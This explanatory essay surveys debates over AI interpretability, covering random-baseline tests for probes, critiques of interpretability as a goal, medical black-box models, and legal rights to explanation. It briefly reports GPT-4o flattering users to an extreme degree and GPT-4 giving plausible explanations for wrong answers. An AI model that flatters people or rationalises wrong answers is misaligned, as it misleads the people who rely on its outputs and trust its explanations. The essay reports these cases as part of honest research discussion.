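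*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. Several popular methods, including some that look for circuits, find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The paper proposes running the same method on many randomised copies of a network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) ÷ (1 + number of copies)

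If none of 100 copies does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, and chance is an unlikely explanation of the result.

The paper applies this test to *probes*, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, probes did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word, and it survives random processing. Someone who compared the probes only with guessing would wrongly conclude that the network had worked out this information.

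Random copies can't solve the deeper problem that several explanations may fit the same evidence. In the paper's example, an input X is 0 or 1, two units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit with only A passes this test, as do the circuit with only B and the circuit with both.

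Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed criteria such as simplicity for choosing between explanations, but simplicity favours the two one-unit circuits equally, and both are incomplete. Different experiments can rule out both. If X is 0 and someone forces A to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that mentions only A. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which experiments will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

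The same caution applies to the spider example. Forcing A to 1 changes the output even though B alone would normally be enough, so a successful swap doesn't show that the model could reach the answer only through the swapped pattern. The removal experiment is better evidence on this point. If the model had a good second route for multi-step reasoning, its success should not have fallen almost to zero. The model also remained fluent, which suggests that the researchers hadn't simply broken it.

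Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead treats explanations as models that researchers build for a purpose, and holds that no single one is correct. This difference matters less for practical work than it seems, because even someone who is sure that the network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others.

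### Whose understanding counts

Suppose the lender gives the refused applicant a printout of every weight in its network and the arithmetic that leads to a score of 0.2. By Erasmus and colleagues' definition, the lender has explained the refusal. But the printout isn't what the applicant asked for, because they can't use it to contest the decision or to get a loan next time. Erasmus and colleagues would probably agree, since they suspect that demands for explainable networks are largely demands for networks that doctors, patients and perhaps the public can understand. They would keep the complex model and interpret it differently for each audience. They would still have to answer Rudin's question of whether people can rely on the interpretation.

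A circuit diagram wouldn't help most applicants either. Kästner and Crook point out that people's trust in technology often rests on the belief that someone understands it deeply. That belief may be enough for a patient who mainly wants experts to have found the dangerous faults. It is less useful to an applicant in a dispute with the lender if everyone who understands the network works for the lender.

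Even experts may not always understand a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it could rely on "alien concepts", which no human can grasp however good the explanation. They call the assumption that such concepts are rare or unimportant *explanatory optimism*, and offer no argument that it is true. Kästner and Crook are fairly confident that it is true, because scientists have often had to invent concepts for unfamiliar things, but the history of biology is only indirect evidence about neural networks.

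Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, which could let many more people read explanations of this kind. Someone with access to the network would still have to check the translation against the mechanism.

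## The view that the interpretability problem is too abstract

By one philosophical standard, the lender could explain its network by printing out the weights, although the refused applicant couldn't do anything with the printout. Some critics think the trouble starts earlier, with a demand so abstract that nobody can tell when a lender or a researcher has met it. They make three separate complaints:

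- "Interpretable" has no settled meaning when people apply it to algorithms.
- Interpretability is a means to other things, such as fair treatment, but researchers treat it as the goal.
- Researchers say that doctors, judges or borrowers demand it, but have seldom asked these people what they want.

A precise definition would settle what the word means, but interpretability could still be the wrong goal, and doctors might still not want it.

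The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes the complaints about meaning and goals in *Against Interpretability* (2020). The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Words like "interpretable" lack a precise meaning for algorithms.
2. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical feature is a correct formal definition of it.
3. In many cases, people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as a justification or protection from discrimination.
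4. Reaching those goals need not involve anything like an interpretation of the algorithm.
5. People who describe the problem as a lack of interpretability have therefore mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and they overlook other solutions.

Krishnan concludes that people should discuss the goals directly where they can.

### A definition with nothing to check it against

People often call a model interpretable if its users can understand it, but that definition leaves open what they have to understand. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, published under the same title, lists three candidates: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, and the reasons that justify it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two ways the inner workings can be obscure: *training opacity*, where experts can't say how the training data led to the model's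 parameters, and *inference opacity*, where they can't say why an input leads to an output. A lender that published a full record of its network's training might still be unable to say why one applicant scored 0.2.

Formal definitions of interpretability are hard to judge when the concept behind them is missing. Suppose a researcher proposes that a model is interpretable if it has at most seven weights. Anyone can count the weights, but the researcher can't find out whether seven is the right limit without knowing what the limit is for. If people should be able to calculate the output by hand, the researcher can time them. If people should be able to notice unfair treatment, the researcher can plant an unfair weight and see how many readers spot it. The two experiments might favour different limits, and the word "interpretable" doesn't determine which one to run.

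This complaint still applies to anyone who calls a model interpretable without saying what that means in practice. It has much less force against a specific claim about who can do what with the model, which is how Lipton had already recommended using the word. Vague concepts can also be useful. Doctors can measure blood pressure and set broken bones even though "health" has no precise definition either.

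In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) would rather clarify the concept of interpretability than drop it. They suggest defining both interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding, which philosophers have studied at length, and they think this work is worthwhile even if it doesn't produce a single definition. In their view, people can reasonably disagree about which aspects of interpretability matter most, but whether someone has addressed a particular aspect is a matter of fact.

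The goals that Krishnan would put in place of interpretability are not always clearer. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that fairness may be too abstract to build into a system. A lender that aims for a "non-discriminatory" system instead of an "interpretable" one still has to define "non-discriminatory" before it can test for it.

### Causes and justifications

Krishnan also argues that an account of how a network produced an output, even if true, doesn't justify accepting that output. As Pedeferri reports the argument, tracing an input's path through a neural network is like explaining a person's answer by listing which of their neurons fired.

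*Justifiability and AI* borrows a related distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating* reason is what moved someone to act, as they saw it, while a *normative* reason is one that justifies the act.

The causes of a decision still matter. If the lender's network reacted to the applicant's postcode, but the applicant heard only that two missed payments justified the refusal, they would not learn from this that the postcode played a part. Beisbart and Räz think people affected by a decision mostly want to know the reasons that justify it, but that giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the decision came about. It doesn't require a full account of how the model works. So Krishnan's distinction is a good argument against giving a circuit diagram to someone who wants a justification, but not against finding out what influenced the decision.

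The distinction is also useful for reading technical work. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) describes a university seminar in which students used the distinction to examine two recent papers on the internals of language models.

### Testing for discrimination from the outside

People can pursue some goals, such as non-discrimination, without interpreting anything. Suppose the lender wants to know whether its network treats men and women alike. It can take the original applications of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who repaid their loans and run them through the network. If the network refuses 50 of the men and 120 of the women, it turns away 5% of reliable men and 12% of reliable women. The lender can also resubmit each application with only the applicant's sex changed and count how many decisions change. If it finds a problem, it can retrain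 the network on better data and run the same tests again.

Someone still has to choose which people to compare. These tests look at people who repaid, whereas a critic might want to compare all applicants. The lender also has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the tests leave out everyone it wrongly refused in the past. But looking inside the network wouldn't supply the missing records.

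A focus on interpretability can hide a simpler solution. In 2015, users found that Google software often labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. *EIS II*, part of a series of posts on interpretability for engineers, describes two fictional researchers who try to fix this problem. Alice works out in detail which neurons and weights process human and gorilla faces. Her account is slightly wrong, and when a colleague uses it to edit the model, the model labels many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training images include very few black people. Retraining on more representative images mostly solves the problem.

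An invented story can't show that Bob's approach usually works better. But the gap in the training data was real, a fact the post credits to Krishnan. According to a reader's comment on the post, Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. That removed the insulting label without making the software any better at recognising people. The fix would have counted as a complete success on a test that measured only this error, so anyone who replaces interpretability with a more concrete goal has to state that goal in full.

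Even scientific understanding may not always require an interpretable model. Beisbart and Räz describe the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument about a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer. Sullivan holds that scientists can use such a network to understand the disease better while knowing little about how the network works, as long as they have good evidence of how it relates to the disease.

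### Faults that nobody thinks to test for

Tests on outputs find only the faults that someone has thought to look for or happens to come across. The lender would never have found the difference between men and women if it hadn't thought to compare them. The classifier that relied on the word "Posting" did well on its test messages, and its developers learned of the problem from explanations.

*a framing for interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that testing many inputs isn't enough if the input that triggers bad behaviour is hard to find or unlike the test data. Suppose a network takes 30 yes-or-no inputs and goes wrong on exactly one combination of them. There are more than a billion combinations, so a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of including the bad one. A description of the network's parts might show where to look.

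Testing an algorithm from the outside can be laborious even when it works. Yoon and colleagues (2021) describe investigators who got around an algorithm's opacity with large, detailed data sets and some creativity. Yoon and colleagues say the inquiry would have been considerably easier if the investigators could have seen the algorithm's reasoning. An applicant who suspects discrimination has no such data and can't run the lender's network a thousand times.

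So far, though, looking inside models hasn't contributed much to this work. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts works on interpretability and is optimistic about it, but if asked today to assess a model's risks, would rely mainly on large teams trying to expose its weaknesses. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and more people try to get around them. The arithmetic about rare failures gives some reason to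 take this forecast seriously.

This reply shows that output tests aren't enough for every purpose. But interpretability is still a means to an end, because finding hidden faults is just another goal it might serve. *EIS II* therefore treats interpretability methods as interchangeable with other ways of learning about a model, such as measuring its accuracy or examining its training data, so an engineer should use whichever works.

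Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan moves too quickly from "interpretability serves other goals" to "pursue those goals without mentioning it". Interpretability might be valuable in itself. It might also be an all-purpose means, like money, which people sensibly want before they have decided what to buy. But interpretability seems less flexible than money, because its different kinds serve different purposes. Someone who asks for it without naming a purpose may get a kind they can't use.

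The complaint that people mistake a means for the end therefore holds only as advice to start from the goals that interpretability is meant to serve. Krishnan concedes that the whole argument "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Grote starts from goals and still favours interpretable models.

### What the doctor won't accept

In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) asks who is demanding interpretability. The paper opens with an imaginary researcher who can train a network to recognise cancer but can't simply pass on its prediction, because "the doctor just won't accept that". Lipton thinks the unease behind such remarks is well founded. But researchers can't build a field on it until they find out what exactly the doctor won't accept, what the doctor wants instead, and whether that is reasonable and possible.

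Some demands may be impossible to meet with any explanation. A borrower might object that software shouldn't decide who gets a loan if it doesn't know what a loan is. If the borrower wants a decision-maker that understands lending, no explanation of a model trained only to predict repayment will satisfy them. Other demands aren't specific to neural networks. Critics complain that networks can't tell an essential association from an accidental one, but linear models can't either.

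Lipton is equally critical of people who dismiss the demand because humans can't explain their decisions either. Hardly anyone who says this has stopped asking other people for explanations. Every speaker at the conference where Lipton presented the paper could explain why they had submitted their work and how they expected this to lead to their attending the conference in California. People explain their actions by drawing on what they know about the world, even though nobody can write down the formula in their heads. Writing down a linear model's formula doesn't explain what in the world its predictions depend on.

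Researchers have since put such questions to some of the people concerned, and the answers vary. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites interviews in which some medical practitioners wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image for a pathologist to examine, so it didn't "have to be very accurate". It also cites a study of two citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings. This evidence is limited, but it is enough to show that doctors don't share one fixed demand. Lipton's complaint still applies when researchers appeal to such a demand without checking it, which remains common, since very few papers on explainable AI include a study with people.

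### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Even if doctors do want explanations, they may be wrong to insist on them. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Engineers understand loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but knowledge of disease is much less complete, so London thinks careful testing is often a better guide than theory. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, treats this as the best objection to its position.

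Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false, but many women had already undergone the operation.

London also reads the asthma example differently from those who use it to argue for interpretable models. A model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death was right about what happened to them under normal care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. A doctor who could read the model might still mistake its associations for causes. London proposes that regulators approve each model only for decisions it has been tested on, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions.

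*Stop comparing spells*, a defence of interpretable methods, gives a hypothetical example that makes London's argument hard to resist. One model predicts cardiac arrest in intensive care from five measurements that doctors understand, and it catches 75% of cases. Another combines hundreds of measurements in ways that nobody can fully interpret, and it catches 85%. For every 100 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, a hospital using the interpretable model would miss ten more. The paper responds that such gaps often arise because developers haven't put enough effort into the interpretable model. London calls it "simply a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board if a gap does exist and nothing else makes up for it.

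Hatherley and colleagues reply that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors have to act on its output. Experts often reject advice from an algorithm even after seeing it do well, and they are more likely to do so if they find it opaque. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time on their own. They follow an opaque model that is right 90% of the time in half of all cases, and a readable model that is right 85% of the time in nine cases out of ten. If their choice to follow a model has nothing to do with whether it is right, their overall accuracy is

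opaque model: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5%

readable model: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 75% = 84%

The readable model is less accurate, so it is the better choice here only if doctors follow it in more than three quarters of cases. They might also follow it when it is wrong, so a hospital would have to measure what they actually do.

London's proposal already allows for much of this. It calls for trials that compare a model with standard care and measure results that matter to patients, not just accuracy. If such a trial found that patients did better with an opaque model, the argument from patient health would favour that model. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque models could bring substantial benefits, and they don't reject them in general. They object to giving accuracy priority everywhere, particularly before anyone has shown that patients benefit. They are right about that, and London's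 demand for trials supports their objection.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that developers have reason to build interpretable models if enough doctors refuse to use anything else, even if the doctors are merely prejudiced. This is sensible advice for a developer who wants people to use a product, but it doesn't show that the doctors are right, and a hospital might do better to change their minds.

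Trials can't settle everything, because some decisions have to be fair as well as effective. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts that London's view of medicine is important but argues that fair procedures require explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. A patient who loses a place in intensive care may be owed reasons, even if the system saves as many lives as possible. By Krishnan's distinction, though, those reasons may be a justification for the rule rather than an account of the model's inner workings. Patients also have more to fear from a system that acts alone than from one that advises a doctor. Blackman's review of the debate finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability.

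### Judging the work by what people do with it

Some interpretability researchers accept that their work should serve further goals, but still call it interpretability. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite Krishnan among those who see too little practical impact in the field. They propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to make useful decisions that they wouldn't have made otherwise, for a purpose beyond interpretability research itself.

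They rate work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely researchers say what someone should do with a finding. A remark that it "could inform safety research" scores low, while exact instructions score high. *Validation* is how well experiments support the proposed action. In one of their successful examples, researchers worked out which training demonstrations were making a robot perform worse, chose the demonstrations accordingly, and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data.

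Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simpler alternatives, not just with each other. This standard is demanding, because in one set of tests, rewording the prompt or training the model further often controlled a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. In the invented story about the photo software, Alice would have to show that her edit worked better than Bob's new training images.

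Researchers would also have to name their audience, which partly answers Lipton's complaint. A developer may need to know which training examples caused an error, while a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features. An auditor needs a summary of the whole system. But researchers can name an audience without asking its members what they want. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer judged the work insufficiently actionable.

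One objection is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. Researchers studying language models found *induction heads*, parts that help a model learn from examples in its prompt, and the discovery later influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of model. Orgad and colleagues accept the objection and don't ask every paper to have an immediate use. They also admit that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives. Their standard therefore can't show that a particular exploratory project is worthless, but it can stop researchers from presenting one as a solution to a practical problem.

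It also lets researchers measure success without first agreeing on what interpretability is, though they still have to agree on which decisions are good. An explanation that helped the refused applicant contest a mistake would be actionable, but so would one that helped the lender discourage complaints.

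## The argument that the demand is too abstract to guide law

Researchers can study interpretability without agreeing on what it is for, but a court has to decide whether a particular lender broke the law. A legal rule therefore has to specify who owes a duty, to whom they owe it, what they must provide, and how to tell whether they have failed. A food labeling law meets these requirements because manufacturers must give buyers a list of ingredients, which a laboratory can check against the food.

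Suppose a legislature requires only that a lender's model "be interpretable". If the lender bought the model from a software company, it isn't clear which of them must comply. The lender can't redesign the model, and the software company never deals with the applicants.

It is also unclear who has to be able to interpret the model. It could be the applicant, the loan officer, a regulator or a judge. Deeks (2019) treats the judge as the main user of a risk score in criminal sentencing, since judges have to give reasons for their sentences and don't want a higher court to overturn them, but an explanation that satisfies a judge may not be useful to the defendant.

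A duty to explain also leaves open what the explanation must contain. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish explanations of an outcome, which list the facts that mattered in one case, from explanations of the logic, which describe the rules. They imagine a lender that gives points for eight features and refuses someone who falls one point short. Any of the eight could have supplied the missing point, so all of them are main reasons for the refusal, and the applicant learns very little from a list of them. The applicant would learn much more from seeing the points table and knowing they missed by one.

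Finally, a court would have trouble recognising a breach. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, favour readable models but doubt that anyone can define them exactly. They compare the task to a US judge's test, "I know it when I see it". Some writers count logistic regression as interpretable, for example, but its weights act on the logarithm of the odds, which most people can't follow. A lender that uses it couldn't know in advance whether it was obeying a law that required interpretable models.

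A legal rule can be vague and still work. Drivers have to take reasonable care, and courts have worked out what that means one case at a time. Deeks expects courts to shape the demand for explanations in a similar way. But judges know that the duty of reasonable care is meant to prevent injuries, whereas they would have to decide what interpretability is for before they could apply a rule requiring it. Krishnan's complaint about mistaking a means for an end therefore matters more in law than in research.

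### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

A law could settle all four matters and still require the wrong thing. Selbst and Barocas argue that people confuse two problems with machine learning. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow its rules but can't make sense of why those rules should predict anything.

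An American credit-scoring system described in 1980 had a rule of this kind. It gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months. The score dropped to 30 after six months and to 27 after a year and a half, and didn't return to 39 until seven and a half years. Anyone who saw this table could look up their points and would know to apply before the six months ran out, but not why the lender gave fewer points to people who had stayed longer. Perhaps new tenants had just passed a landlord's checks, or perhaps the pattern in the old records was a coincidence.

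People are good at inventing such stories, which makes them poor evidence. In a well-known demonstration of LIME, the explanations showed that a network used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. This seems easy to explain, because wolves live in snowy places. Yet Selbst and Barocas admit that they disagreed about which animal had been pictured in the snow until they checked the source, and that either version had seemed plausible.

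Intuition works best when a rule is obviously wrong. Doctors knew at once that something was wrong when the pneumonia model linked asthma to a lower risk of death. If the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk, they wouldn't have known whether to dismiss the result or investigate it. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody expected, so cases like this will be common.

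Some legal scholars would settle cases involving unexplained patterns with a default rule. Pauline Kim discusses a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the one that came with the computer. Kim would make it illegal for an employer to use such a pattern if doing so put a protected group at a disadvantage and nobody could explain the pattern. Selbst and Barocas object that the choice of browser might reflect a real trait that nobody has identified. They add that a ban could preserve a disadvantage if the unexplained input made the model less unequal. That is a fair objection to a strict ban. But Kim's rule at least decides who bears the burden when nobody knows why a pattern holds, and it is reasonable to put that burden on the employer who chose to use it.

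A rule can also be visible, sensible and accurate, and still not justify what a company does with it. Selbst and Barocas give the example of predatory lending, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a lender publishes its formula and uses it to find 200 people who each have a 5% chance of default. Half live in a town with several banks and half in a town with none. The lender offers each person a one-year loan of 1,000. In each town about five people will repay nothing, so the lender needs about 1,053 from each of the other 95 to get its money back, which means interest of about 5.3% covers the risk. The lender charges 8% in the town with banks and 25% in the town without, because people there have nowhere else to borrow.

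Everyone can read this formula, and its predictions are right. But it doesn't contain the lender's reason for charging 25%, so even a perfect explanation of the model would leave that reason out. Much of the law on lending, employment and discrimination concerns whether such a reason is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas conclude that making models understandable is necessary for judging them but often not enough. The lending example suggests that it isn't always necessary, since a regulator could condemn the 25% rate without seeing the formula.

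### A right that each person has to use alone

Many proposals would give each person a right to an explanation of decisions about them. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubt that this is the right remedy, because the harms that worry people usually come from how a system treats groups. The lender described earlier refused 5% of reliable men and 12% of reliable women. Each of the 120 women it refused could receive a true explanation, such as that her income was too low, but she would see only her own case and so would not learn that the lender refused reliable women more than twice as often as reliable men.

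A right of this kind also leaves the work to the person who was harmed. They have to find out that a computer made the decision, ask for an explanation, understand it and then complain. Edwards and Veale point to consumer finance, where people have long had rights to information but haven't always obtained fair treatment or an effective remedy. They compare the danger to that of privacy notices, which people accept without reading. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they call this a "transparency fallacy", meaning that people get the illusion of a remedy instead of a real one, and they suggest a "right to better decisions".

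They would rely more on duties that apply before anyone complains. Developers would assess a system's risks in advance and design it with privacy in mind, and independent bodies could certify it. Regulators and campaign groups would examine the whole system for accuracy and bias. These measures suit the 120 women much better, but they could miss one applicant whom the lender refused after confusing them with someone else.

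### What reasons do in law

Lawyers may ask machines for reasons because the law has long asked people for them. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four functions of giving reasons in law and ask whether explanations for ordinary users of AI systems can perform them:

- *Better decisions.* An official who has to write down reasons decides more slowly and carefully, and worries about what colleagues and higher courts will think. A model feels no such pressure, and an explanation produced afterwards doesn't alter its prediction.
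- *Due process.* People need reasons in order to challenge a decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that current methods give experts a clue to follow up, which most people couldn't use. The company also has a motive to choose a misleading explanation, since its interests often conflict with those of the person asking.
- *Respect for people as agents.* Giving someone reasons treats them as a person who can judge for themselves. It is uncertain whether a machine can show this kind of respect.
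- *Authority.* Reasons make people more willing to accept a decision. Explanations from machines may do this very well.

It is dangerous for an explanation to succeed only at the last function. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for wrong answers. A lender could meet a legal duty to explain its decisions and receive fewer complaints without changing how it decides.

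The argument about better decisions is incomplete, because a duty to explain can put pressure on the people who build and choose a model, even though it can't put pressure on the model itself. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention this effect and say it is probably small, but they don't test it. Credit scoring suggests that it can be large. Selbst and Barocas observe that modern credit models don't seem to be as convoluted as the old residence table, and think this is probably because American law makes lenders give reasons for refusals. Lenders commonly require a score to move in only one direction as an input rises, which makes those reasons easier to produce. So a duty to explain individual decisions may have led lenders to build simpler models, although nobody has shown what they would have built without it.

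### Explanations that only look like reasons

Babic and Cohen make a related complaint about methods such as LIME and SHAP, whose explanations they call "insincere-by-design". They imagine a law school that admits students on the basis of their university grades, out of 4, and their score on an entrance test, which goes up to 180. The school could use a readable rule, such as admitting everyone for whom

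test score ÷ 100 + grades ÷ 2 is more than 3.5

A student who scored 170 on the test would know they needed grades above 3.6. But suppose the school uses a neural network and explains it with a straight line that matches the network's decisions for typical applicants. In Babic and Cohen's invented data, a student with a test score of 175 needs grades of about 3.0 according to the line. The network requires at least 3.4, so a student who trusted the line could reapply and be rejected again.

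The school could fit a new line for each student, but students who compared explanations would find that they had supposedly faced different rules. Babic and Cohen liken this to a court clerk who is asked why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school diploma in prison, and gives the missing diploma as the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk has no idea whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the same method would have produced the lack of a blue T-shirt as the reason.

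This is a strong argument against presenting a local approximation as the rule the school applied, but a weaker one against local explanations in general. Two students can fail for different reasons under one rule, so different explanations don't prove that either is false. The school could also still give each student a counterfactual that it had checked on the network. Babic and Cohen limit their criticism to LIME and similar methods, and accept that letting people try out different inputs has some value.

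Babic and Cohen also consider an objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who holds that law requires a justification for a decision rather than its actual cause. On this view, a bank that refuses a loan may cite any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if it doesn't know why the model refused it. They answer with an example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says the gap between them had grown too large. Either reason would justify slowing down, but the pilot behind will expect the wrong thing next time, and the two may crash. The refused applicant has the same problem if they spend a year raising their income when the model's decision depended on something else.

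A false but respectable reason can also hide discrimination. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never counts a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own. Babic and Cohen accept that courts often have to take a judge's stated reasons at face value, because people don't reliably know their own motives. A readable model doesn't have this limitation, so they see no excuse for accepting substitute reasons where such a model would do.

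Even so, Babic and Cohen would not require readable models everywhere, because they think this could reduce accuracy and hold back innovation. They tentatively support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake. Such a ban would again raise the problem of defining "opaque", although courts would at least know what the ban was meant to protect.

### What the critics would require instead

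Critics of a general demand for interpretability have proposed several more specific duties. Rudin, who wants the law to promote interpretable models, suggests two others. The first would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker duty would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

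| Requirement | What someone must do | What would show a breach | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The developer records its choices and the reasons for them | Missing or false records | Which choices are acceptable |
| Outcome testing | The lender compares results across groups | No test, or a gap above a set limit | Which groups, which measure, what limit |
| Audit | An outside body examines the whole system | The lender refuses access or fails the audit | The standard for passing |
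| Rudin's ban | The lender avoids a black box if a readable model does as well | Someone produces such a model | What counts as readable, and as equal |
| Rudin's duty to report | The lender publishes the accuracy of readable models | A missing or false report | Which methods to try, and how hard |

Selbst and Barocas's main proposal is that developers document what they wanted the model to achieve, what limits they worked under, which alternatives they rejected, and how staff use the output. For example, a lender could train its model to predict profit or to predict default, and it may be hard to tell which from the finished model. Developers could publish these records or keep them private until a regulator or a court asks for them.

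Selbst and Barocas illustrate the benefit of documentation with a lender that uses social media data and refuses a disproportionate number of black applicants. In court, an engineer who can say only that the data predicted default would lose under a rule like Kim's. With good records, the engineer might show that the team had tested the model without the social media data and found that this version treated black applicants worse. The court could also learn that the team knew of a fairer model and rejected it to save money. The court would still have to decide whether that saving was a good enough reason, but the records would let it address the question directly. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full records. A company could also write careful records for a bad model, so documentation works best together with tests of what the model does.

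Rudin's ban still contains the word "interpretable", so it is partly open to the same objection that the term is too abstract. It also depends on what counts as the same performance. If a network gets 870 of 1,000 test loans right and a short decision tree gets 865, the gap could be due to chance. But if the gap is real, the tree would make 5,000 more wrong decisions per million loans. Someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Someone also has to look for the tree, and a lender that would rather keep its network has little reason to search hard.

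The duty to report is easier to enforce. A regulator could list the methods a lender has to try, such as decision trees with no more than 20 end points, and check the results on the lender's test data. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but lenders could comply with it without first deciding what interpretability means. A lender could still use the network, but the report would show the public how much accuracy the lender gained by choosing a model that people can't read.

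These duties are less abstract than "the model must be interpretable" because each requires someone to do something that an outsider can check. They don't remove the hard judgments about fairness and acceptable cost, but they make it easier to see who is making them. Documentation, outcome testing and audits can also be combined, but none of them gives a refused loan applicant the reason for the refusal.

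### Why a person may still be owed reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) on the grounds that people need *informed self-advocacy* when institutions have power over them. This is the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. People need some idea of the rules to plan their lives, and they need to know how the rules were applied in their case before they can object to a mistake. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* also connects the need to know how a decision was reached with the chance to challenge or appeal it.

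An individual right to an explanation can expose errors that checks on the whole system miss, which answers much of the case against such a right. Suppose a lender's records are complete, its results are equal across groups, and an auditor has approved the whole system. The lender may still have refused one applicant because someone typed two missed payments into the wrong file. The applicant is the person most likely to spot the error, but only if the lender tells them it counted two missed payments.

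The need to plan is harder to satisfy, because rules that change every month are little use to someone who will apply again next year. Selbst and Barocas also worry that explanations of this kind teach people to do better under the existing rules without addressing whether those rules are fair, and so shift responsibility for bad results from the designers to the people affected. That would be a serious loss if the explanation replaced the other duties, but a legislature can require both.

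A right to reasons can also be much more specific than a demand for interpretable models. For example, a law could require a lender to tell each refused applicant which recorded facts counted against them, and to name at least one realistic change that would have led to approval. A regulator could check the explanation by altering those facts or making the suggested change, then running the model again. The lender could meet this duty while using a neural network, provided that what it told the applicant about their case was true. The lender would still need other evidence to show that it was right to count those facts.

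## What courts and legislators have required in practice

Lenders in the European Union and the United States must give rejected applicants some explanation of the decision. The European duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR included a right to an explanation. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that it does, in a case about a phone contract.

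### The dispute over the GDPR

The disagreement concerned three passages:

- *Article 22* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation.
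- *Article 15(1)(h)* lets people ask whether an organisation makes such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".
- *Recital 71* lists safeguards for automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

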